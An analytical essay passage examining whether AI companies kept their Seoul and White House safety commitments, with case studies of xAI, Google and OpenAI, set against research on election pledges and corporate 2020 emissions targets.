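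A company could choose its own thresholds, run its own tests and decide whether a risk was intolerable. Each signatory therefore promised both a precise, checkable act and a vague, mostly hidden standard of conduct. Seoul is a better test than most because the company, the audience and the date of signing are the same for both promises.

METR reviewed the published frameworks in March 2025 and listed 12 companies that had one. Ten were among the original 16 signatories, and the other two were Nvidia and the coding company Magic.

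| Position when the Paris summit was held | Original signatories |
|---|---|
| Had published a framework (9) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
| Had published a draft (1) | xAI |
| Not on METR's list (6) | IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

So nine of the 16 met the deadline, or ten if we count a draft. One of the other six may have published something it considered a framework but METR did not.

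Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the promise required almost nothing new from them. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and G42 started from nothing, and all four published in the ten days or so before the deadline, the close of the Paris summit. The deadline almost certainly affected when they published, since four companies on two continents are unlikely to have finished together by chance, and it may be the reason some of them published at all. This is among the better pieces of evidence for the visibility prediction, because the timing suggests that the promise changed what companies did, which a count of kept promises can't show.

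But missing the deadline seems to have had few consequences. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, reports that Mistral and Z.ai still had no published framework in June 2026, 16 months after the summit in France where it was due. The institute gave Mistral an F and Z.ai a D-minus on safety frameworks, and said that companies without a framework got some credit for having signed safety commitments. One of its reviewers dismissed those signatures as "generic".

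### xAI's missed date

xAI published an eight-page draft on 10 February 2025, the day the summit opened. The draft covered only future models that the company was not yet developing, and it didn't explain how xAI would identify and apply safeguards, which was a central part of what the company had signed in Seoul. xAI said it would publish a revised version within three months.

That gave xAI until 10 May. It missed the deadline, and The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed this out within days. xAI released a major new model, Grok 4, on 9 July. It published its Risk Management Framework on 20 August, 102 days late.

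xAI's case strongly supports the first step of the visibility argument. People knew almost at once that xAI had missed its date, without a leak or any argument about what "three months" meant. The case supports the later steps less well. xAI's customers didn't leave, no government punished it, and it launched its most important product of the year while the document was overdue. It did eventually publish, though it could have let the matter drop. Embarrassment may have contributed, but so may the prospect of laws in California and the European Union that would require such documents anyway.

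xAI therefore published its framework later than it had promised, and the content is still weak. The Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that xAI has no procedure connecting the crossing of a risk threshold to a decision about releasing the model. Its reviewers concluded that the thresholds are in effect not binding. It would be difficult to show that xAI had ever broken the framework.

### Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

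A commitment to publish that sets no date can lead to a dispute, as it did with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google made the model available to the public on 25 March 2025 and described it as its most intelligent. It published the model card, the customary report on what a model can do and how the company tested it, 22 days later, on 16 April. The first version was about six pages long, and outside experts complained that it had very little detail on safety.

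In the White House commitments, Google promised to publish reports on significant new models, including its safety evaluations of them. In Seoul, it promised to be transparent about how it was implementing its safety framework. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments.

Google first answered in April that the March version was an "experimental" release, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a model card when the model became generally available. It later replied to the letter that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that outside testers such as Britain's AI Security Institute had examined its models. It also published a longer technical report in June.

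Google's answer is weak where it relies on calling the model experimental. Most people would call a model publicly released if anybody can open a website and use it, whatever label the company puts on it. If that label postpones the report, a company can postpone it for as long as it likes. Google's answer is fairly strong on timing. Common sense and industry custom support publishing the report on the day of release, but neither set of commitments specified how soon it had to appear.

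In both this case and xAI's, anyone could see that a document was missing, and the only difference that matters here is how specific the promises were. xAI had set a deadline, so nobody disputed that it was late. Google had set no date and could defend itself by interpreting the word "release", so it could plausibly deny a breach. The more specific promise didn't lead to faster publication. Google took 22 days to publish its report, while xAI published 102 days after its own deadline.

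### What happened to the frameworks afterwards

A company met the Seoul deadline by publishing a framework, but it could rewrite that framework the following week. Several companies made their requirements conditional on what their competitors did.

Google DeepMind published a version of its Frontier Safety Framework on 4 February 2025, six days before the deadline set by the Paris summit. In it, the company warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It reasoned that safeguards at one company protect society only if the other relevant companies have them too.

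OpenAI added a more detailed clause in April 2025, saying it "may adjust" its requirements if another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's.

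| Part of OpenAI's clause | Who can check it |
|---|---|
| Another company has released a high-risk system | Outsiders can see the release, but "high-risk" depends on tests |
| That company lacks comparable safeguards | Mostly people inside that company |
| OpenAI publicly acknowledges the adjustment | Anyone |
| The adjustment doesn't meaningfully add to overall risk | OpenAI, by its own judgement |
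| OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective | People with access to both companies |

The public acknowledgement is the most valuable part, because without it OpenAI could weaken a safeguard quietly. Critics would learn that the company had relaxed the safeguard, but they would still have to take its word for nearly everything that justified the decision.

OpenAI, like Hassabis on military AI, reasonably argues that holding back achieves less once others don't. However, it made its commitment depend on a competitor's conduct, which neither it nor the governments in Seoul control. The least careful company in the industry can therefore affect what the others require of themselves.

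The Future of Life Institute reported in its July 2026 index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached dangerous thresholds. Anthropic did so when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The index's reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost", and one thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

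For the index, the institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F, though not every expert graded every area. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C-plus, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C.

These grades are opinions, even if well-informed ones, and the institute is a campaign group. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement that the institute itself organised, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. Another is whether a company answered the institute's survey. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report about themselves.

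The finding about weakened pledges depends less on the grades than most of the index does, because the frameworks are public and readers can compare old and new versions. They might still disagree about whether a particular edit weakened a pledge. Google DeepMind and OpenAI kept most of their other requirements, and the index also praises Google DeepMind for extending its framework to cover manipulation and the company's internal use of models.

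The companies could give their side in a survey before the grading. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai returned it, but xAI did not, for the first time since the index began. The companies' public explanations are more relevant here, and OpenAI's and Google's are much the same as the one Kaplan gave for Anthropic.

One of the index's reviewers objects, as Anthropic's critics did, that every company can then use the others as its excuse. The institute calls this an incentive for "a collective race to the bottom". The Seoul commitments should have helped, since 16 companies signed together to reassure each other that all of them were bound. But six of them had nothing on METR's list at the deadline, and more than a year later two still had nothing. A publicly broken promise may shame the company that broke it, but it can also give the others a reason to relax.

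Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the seven reviewers, says in the Future of Life Institute's summary that companies are now planning to release systems even if doing so is demonstrably unsafe. That claim is stronger than the documents support. A company that reserves the right to lower its requirements hasn't necessarily decided to lower them. Anthropic held back its Mythos model for months in the same year that it withdrew its pledge to pause.

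Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the index as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable alternative. The pledges to pause did erode, but the five companies that had frameworks were still publishing and updating them in 2026, in some cases at greater length. So within the same set of promises, the precise, checkable commitment to publish a framework survived better than the looser one about when to stop.

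This is the reverse of what the erosion prediction implies, but the two parts differed greatly in cost. A few staff can write a framework in a few months, whereas a company that pauses a leading model could lose a large share of its market. The five companies also had a growing legal reason to keep publishing. According to the index, they updated their frameworks as compliance deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. A government can later make part of a voluntary promise compulsory, and a law requiring a company to publish a document is much easier to write than one requiring it to pause.

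### The White House accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a roughly one-page agreement with President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that the accord created no new regulatory requirements.

The companies promised four layers of checks on their own models. They will monitor what the models can do during training and use, and make sure the models don't hack into systems. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator will check it again. An independent committee of each company's board will receive the reports and make sure any problems get fixed. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, in The Western Journal,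 quotes the signatories as writing that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law as the technology develops.

The accord focuses more than the 2023 commitments on who does the checking and less on what a safe model would be, which makes parts of it easier to verify. For example, it is much easier to find out whether a company has an auditor than whether it has given "significant attention" to biological risks.

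But the signatories set no dates, and the accord doesn't define "robust" controls. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes no common auditor or testing method. Each company can hire its own auditor and agree with them on what to examine.

Officials met the companies on 3 December to discuss how to carry out the accord, and the dates came from that meeting. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists what the White House said they agreed.

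| Promise | Date | What outsiders could confirm | What they would still not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team | 31 December 2026 | That the company says it has one | Whether the team can overrule anyone |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | The auditor's name, if the company publishes it | What the auditor saw and found |
| Announce a process for internal controls | 31 December 2026 | Whether the announcement appeared | Whether the process works |
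| Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 | The standards, if the company publishes them | Whether staff follow them |
| Hold a meeting of the independent board committee | 31 January 2027, as an aim | Who sits on the committee | What it was told and what it decided |

Vague promises rarely become more specific after companies have signed them. In most of the cases so far, companies loosened a promise as it became inconvenient. Here a government asked for dates when the agreement was only two months old and the publicity was still recent. The wording is softest for the board committee, whose meeting the companies "will aim" to hold by the end of January.

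Outsiders can check only the announcement without further help. For the other items, they depend on what the companies choose to publish. Under the released wording, the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and no one is required to show their findings to the public or the government. In 2025, Wang and colleagues recommended that companies publish a report six months after making commitments like these, explaining what they had done about each one. The accord has no such provision. A new law could partly fill the gap. California has just created a process for validating AI auditors, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

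The same promise also requires much more change from some signatories than from others. Anthropic already had METR working inside the company when the December dates were set, so it can probably meet the auditing deadline with an arrangement it had already chosen. When the Future of Life Institute collected its evidence in June, xAI had no advisory, audit or oversight body and no defined decision-maker for safety. If xAI has an auditor, an internal team and a functioning board committee by the end of January, the accord will have changed how the company operates. Asking xAI for the auditor's name would show whether it is late again.

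## What larger sets of promises show: elections and corporate climate targets

Whatever xAI does by the end of January will add only one more case to a small collection. Only a handful of companies build frontier AI, so a single unusual episode, such as the week in which OpenAI's board fired Altman, can change the overall findings. Political parties and large corporations have made far more promises, and researchers have followed up hundreds or thousands of them at a time. These studies give a better idea of how often promises fail and whether anyone minds, although parties and companies with climate targets are in a rather different position from an AI lab.

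### Election pledges

Royed, Thomson and colleagues (2017) studied over 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries and found that many governing parties are very likely to keep theirs. An earlier manuscript, *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* by Thomson, Royed and colleagues, covers 54 of these campaigns. In it, governing parties at least partly kept 59 percent of their 8,547 pledges. British governments, all single-party majorities, at least partly kept 86 percent of theirs. Yet in 31 of the 33 countries in one international survey, more respondents disagreed than agreed that members of parliament try to keep their election promises.

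The researchers counted a statement as a pledge only if they could find evidence of whether the party had kept it. A promise that the government would show "respect for families" didn't qualify, however firmly the party worded it. The figures therefore show that parties often keep precise promises, but they include no vague ones for comparison. A study like this would have counted Anthropic's 14-day wait but not OpenAI's mission statement.

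Fulfilment still varied widely among testable pledges. Governing parties at least partly kept 89 percent of their 755 promises to leave something as it was. For the other 7,792 pledges, which mostly required a change, the rate works out at 56 percent. Wording can't easily explain that gap. Leaving things alone is easier than changing them, which supports the view that the difficulty of keeping a pledge matters more than its wording. For years, Google's weapons ban was also an easy promise to leave things as they were.

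The odds of keeping a pledge were also roughly a third as high for parties in coalitions as for parties that governed alone. A coalition party has to persuade its partners. An AI lab that has promised some of its own chips to safety research usually has more control over the outcome than either kind of government, so it has less excuse for breaking its promise.

The selection effect could explain part of the high success rate. In Germany, 45 percent of the opposition's pledges came true at least in part, sometimes because the governing parties had promised the same thing and sometimes because any government would have done it. So a promise can come true without having changed anything. But parties also promise things they don't expect to deliver. Thomson and colleagues note that US Republican platforms regularly pledged a constitutional amendment to ban abortion, although the party had little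 chance of passing one. Such a pledge shows important supporters that the party is on their side. A lab might make an unrealistic safety pledge for a similar reason.

To test how well they agreed with one another, seven of the election researchers separately judged 40 pledges as fully, partly or not kept. Pairs of them agreed 93 percent of the time on average. The two people who scored the White House commitments agreed only 75.6 percent of the time, even though they had just two options. The election researchers had an advantage, because they all worked from evidence that a specialist on the country had collected for them. Even so, the comparison suggests that people can agree fairly easily on whether someone broke a precise promise, as the visibility argument requires.

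### Vague and specific candidates for Congress

Tracy Sulkin, a political scientist at the University of Illinois, compared vague and specific promises directly. She studied television advertisements by 391 winning candidates for the US House of Representatives and 84 for the Senate in 1998, 2000 and 2002, according to Live Science's *Study: Candidates Really Do Keep Promises*. For each issue a candidate raised, she checked whether the candidate later introduced or co-sponsored a bill about it before the next campaign. She didn't use votes, because individual legislators have little control over the final version of a bill.

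Candidates who had raised an issue were more active on it in the next Congress than candidates who hadn't. But Sulkin said in a University of Illinois News Bureau interview, *Do a candidate’s promises match their deeds when elected?*, that being vague or specific made no difference. Candidates gave details when the race was close, not when they cared more about the issue. Members with safer seats often followed through more, except for a small group who faced almost no opposition.

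If Sulkin is right, candidates are specific because an opponent pressures them, which weakens one version of the selection effect, in which people are specific only about what they already mean to do. OpenAI's 20 percent pledge may have had a similar origin, since the company announced it in a post that invited researchers to apply for jobs. A precise number could reflect how much a company needs to impress somebody and be weak evidence of its plans.

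However, Sulkin's measure leaves out most of what a specific promise adds. Suppose one candidate promises to protect the environment and another promises to halve mercury pollution from power stations within five years. If both then co-sponsor a bill to enlarge a national park, both have followed through on the environment by this measure, even though the second has done nothing about mercury. By the same standard, OpenAI would have followed through on its compute pledge as soon as the superalignment team published its first experiments.

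Co-sponsoring a bill also takes little effort, and most bills never become law. *Outcome Consequential Campaigning* (2024), a working paper on lawmaking in the House, raises the possibility that campaigns predict how legislators behave without policy changing as a result. Sulkin's result is good evidence that candidates who are specific about an issue are no more interested in it than vague ones, but much weaker evidence about whether they do the particular thing they promised.

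Any comparison of specific and vague promises needs a test that works for both. Researchers who hold politicians to their exact words have to leave out vague promises, which are not exact enough to check this way. A looser test, such as whether the politician was active on the same issue, can include them, but it also counts specific promises as kept when the politician did much less than promised. Wang and colleagues faced the same problem with the White House commitments.

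### Promises that governments leave until later

Duval's thesis on Canadian election promises, *Les promesses électorales* (2018), examined when governments keep their pledges. It covers 828 pledges by federal governments between 1993 and 2015 and 603 by Quebec governments between 1994 and 2014. Federal governments kept 68 percent at least in part, and Quebec's kept 60 percent. The table shows the share of outstanding pledges that governments kept each year, calculated from Duval's counts.

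| Year of the term | Canada | Quebec |
|---|---|---|
| First | 35% of 828 | 25% of 603 |
| Second | 30% of 542 | 27% of 452 |
| Third | 23% of 377 | 19% of 328 |
| Later | 10% of 291 | 9% of 266 |

These percentages are too low for the later years, because some minority governments lost office early and could keep no promises after that. But Duval found much the same pattern with a statistical model, and again after excluding minority governments. The chance of keeping a promise fell quickly after about two years.

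The chance of a promise being kept fell over time, although governments might have been expected to save popular promises for the months before an election, when voters would remember them. Duval suggests that priorities change, economic conditions change, and groups within the party start to want other things. The chance also fell faster when the budget was in poor shape. Another possible explanation is that governments deal with the easy promises first, so the ones left after two years were never likely to succeed. Duval also says that nobody knows yet whether the pattern holds outside Canada and Quebec.

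If labs behave at all like these governments, we should be wary of pledges with long, open schedules. OpenAI gave itself four years to provide the compute it had promised, and according to Kahn's sources it fell far short in the first year. A short, fixed deadline may help, as it seems to have with the Seoul safety frameworks, but many election pledges have no deadline except the end of the term.

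Duval also studied news coverage of 244 pledges that Canada's Conservative Party made at the 2008 and 2011 elections, and found that the media tend to alert voters when a government breaks one. He describes research by Naurin and Oscarsson, which found that voters judge more accurately whether a government has kept a pledge when the pledge is specific rather than vague.

This attention does not always make a government keep its promise. Justin Trudeau's Liberals promised that the 2015 federal election would be the last under first-past-the-post voting, in which the candidate with the most votes in each district wins the seat. The promise was easy to check, and three large newspapers published 320 articles on electoral reform in the following year. Trudeau dropped the idea anyway, and the same papers published another 446 in the year after that. His government had still kept 78 percent of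 its 353 pledges by May 2018.

Voters seem to care about a party's overall record. One political scientist compared governing parties in 14 countries and found that the ones who kept more of their pledges tended to do better at the next election.

### Corporate emissions targets for 2020

Companies that miss their climate targets seem to have much less to fear. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (*Nature Climate Change*, 2025), Jiang, Kim and Lu followed 1,041 companies whose targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions were due in 2020. The companies had reported these targets to CDP, which collects environmental data from businesses. The study included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80 percent of either a company's direct emissions or those from the energy it bought. On average, the companies had promised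 a cut of about 24 percent.

| What happened to the target | Companies | Share | Companies whose result reached the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 633 | 60.8% | 48 |
| Missed | 88 | 8.5% | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7% | 0 |

A target "disappeared" if the company hadn't met it and stopped reporting on it before the result was due, but still sent other data to CDP. The Finnish airline Finnair is an example. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that Finnair's financial statements for 2020 didn't mention its target for that year. The airline had set new targets for 2025 and 2045 instead.

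Many of the companies that dropped a target would have missed it, though some had replaced it with a more ambitious one. Where a company had promised to cut its total emissions by a set amount, Jiang and colleagues could use its later emissions figures to work out the result, and 63 percent of these dropped targets would have been missed. If that rate held for all 320 companies that dropped targets, about 200 would have missed them, and the overall failure rate would be about 28 percent instead of 8.5 percent. Roughly seven in ten of the companies that fell short would then never have reported it.

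Only 15 percent of the disappearances came in 2020, so the pandemic doesn't explain them. Most companies had stopped mentioning their targets before then, just as labs have withdrawn conditional pledges before anyone could show that the conditions had been met.

Jiang and colleagues then checked whether companies were penalized for missing their targets. Share prices and trading volume didn't react significantly. Shareholders didn't put forward more environmental proposals, and news coverage didn't turn more negative. Rating agencies generally didn't lower the companies' environmental scores, though MSCI did for those that had missed unambitious targets. Yet companies' environmental scores and media coverage had improved when they first announced their targets.

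Hardly anyone checked these promises, though each had a number and a date, and the company itself had supplied the figures. Under the visibility prediction, such promises should do well. But a company has nothing to fear from breaking a checkable promise unless outsiders actually check it.

The three companies whose failures reached the news were FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan. All three had admitted the failure in their own sustainability reports. Around the time of the articles, Kraft Heinz's shares fell about 5.8 percent and FedEx's about 4.2 percent, after adjusting for wider market movements. Both companies also received environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Two cases can't show that the news caused the declines, but they suggest that there may be a penalty when people hear about a missed target. If so, it affects the companies that admit their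 failures. The researchers found reports for 78 of the 88 companies that failed, and only 26 of those acknowledged it.

Disclosure laws didn't obviously help. Companies in countries with compulsory environmental reporting or a price on carbon met fewer of their targets, because more of the targets disappeared. Jiang and colleagues suggest that these companies were under more pressure, so they preferred dropping a target to being seen missing it. The company in the earlier made-up example also withdrew its pledge to avoid a heavier penalty, but it got bad publicity for doing so. Here most companies withdrew silently, and the researchers detected no harm to them. Companies in countries without such laws may also have exaggerated their success. Companies that the media covered more often on climate issues met more of their targets and let fewer disappear, though this is only a correlation.

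The evidence is mixed on whether companies are more likely to miss targets that are expensive to meet. Companies in high-emitting industries met fewer targets, and in the energy sector about 39 percent of companies stopped reporting on their targets, while only two reported a miss. But the companies that missed their targets had not promised larger cuts than the others, so the size of the cut doesn't explain their failure.

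When a company misses a profit target, its shares tend to fall, its chief executive may lose part of a bonus, and the press coverage is usually bad. These are often the same sorts of companies, with the same investors, as those that miss climate targets. But profit figures follow common accounting rules and come out on dates known in advance, so analysts and journalists are waiting for them. Jiang and colleagues recommend setting similar dates for emissions results. An AI lab could likewise publish the results of all its safety pledges on a set date each year.

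Long-range climate pledges seem more durable. Net Zero Climate's *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (2025) found that the number of net zero targets grew that year despite a political backlash, and that rollbacks remained the exception. But many of these targets aren't due until around 2050, so their survival is weak evidence about what the companies are doing.

Every target that Jiang and colleagues studied was dated and numerical, so none of this shows whether vague climate promises do better or worse. A fair test would compare the later emissions of companies that promised a specific cut by a specific year with those of similar companies that promised only to reduce their impact. Climate policy is a good place to try this because researchers can measure a company's emissions even if its promise contains no number, so they could judge both groups by the same standard.

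### What carries over to AI labs

The three settings differ in who is watching and what they can see.

| | Governing parties | Companies with 2020 climate targets | AI labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can they change the promise later? | They can break it, but the manifesto stays as published | Yes, often without anyone noticing | Yes, though readers can often compare versions |
| What can outsiders see? | Laws and budgets | Emissions, mostly as the company reports them | Publications and product releases, but rarely internal budgets |
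| When does someone judge the result? | At the next election | In the target year, if anyone looks | No fixed time for most pledges |
| Who could impose a penalty? | Voters | Investors, customers and rating agencies | Staff, customers, investors and governments |

A party that breaks its promises has to ask much the same voters for their support a few years later. Labs face no regular vote on whether they kept their word, though they do have to keep hiring, and researchers who feel misled can leave. We should therefore probably not expect labs to keep their pledges at the high rates that parties do.

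The climate results may be too pessimistic a guide to AI labs, because labs are watched more closely. Nobody can closely follow a thousand companies' emissions targets, but there are only a few frontier labs and many people watch them. People spotted xAI's missed deadline and Google's deleted weapons ban within days. In this respect, labs' published promises are more like those of Canadian governments than those of the companies in the CDP data. Most companies with climate targets escaped a penalty because nobody knew. xAI and Google lost very little even after people noticed, because those people couldn't do much about it.

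In the climate study, companies that set emissions targets later tended to have worse environmental records. Jiang and colleagues think this may be because those companies had seen that nobody was holding the earlier ones to account. The second group of AI companies to sign the White House commitments also scored lower than the first, though it may have been further behind to begin with.

Promises about a lab's internal resources are harder for outsiders to check than climate targets. Companies went on reporting their emissions after they stopped mentioning their targets, so Jiang and colleagues could work out that most of the vanished targets would have failed. Outsiders can't do the same for OpenAI's compute pledge, because OpenAI has never published how much of its compute goes to alignment. If a lab published that figure every year, outsiders could track it even after the lab dropped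 its promise.
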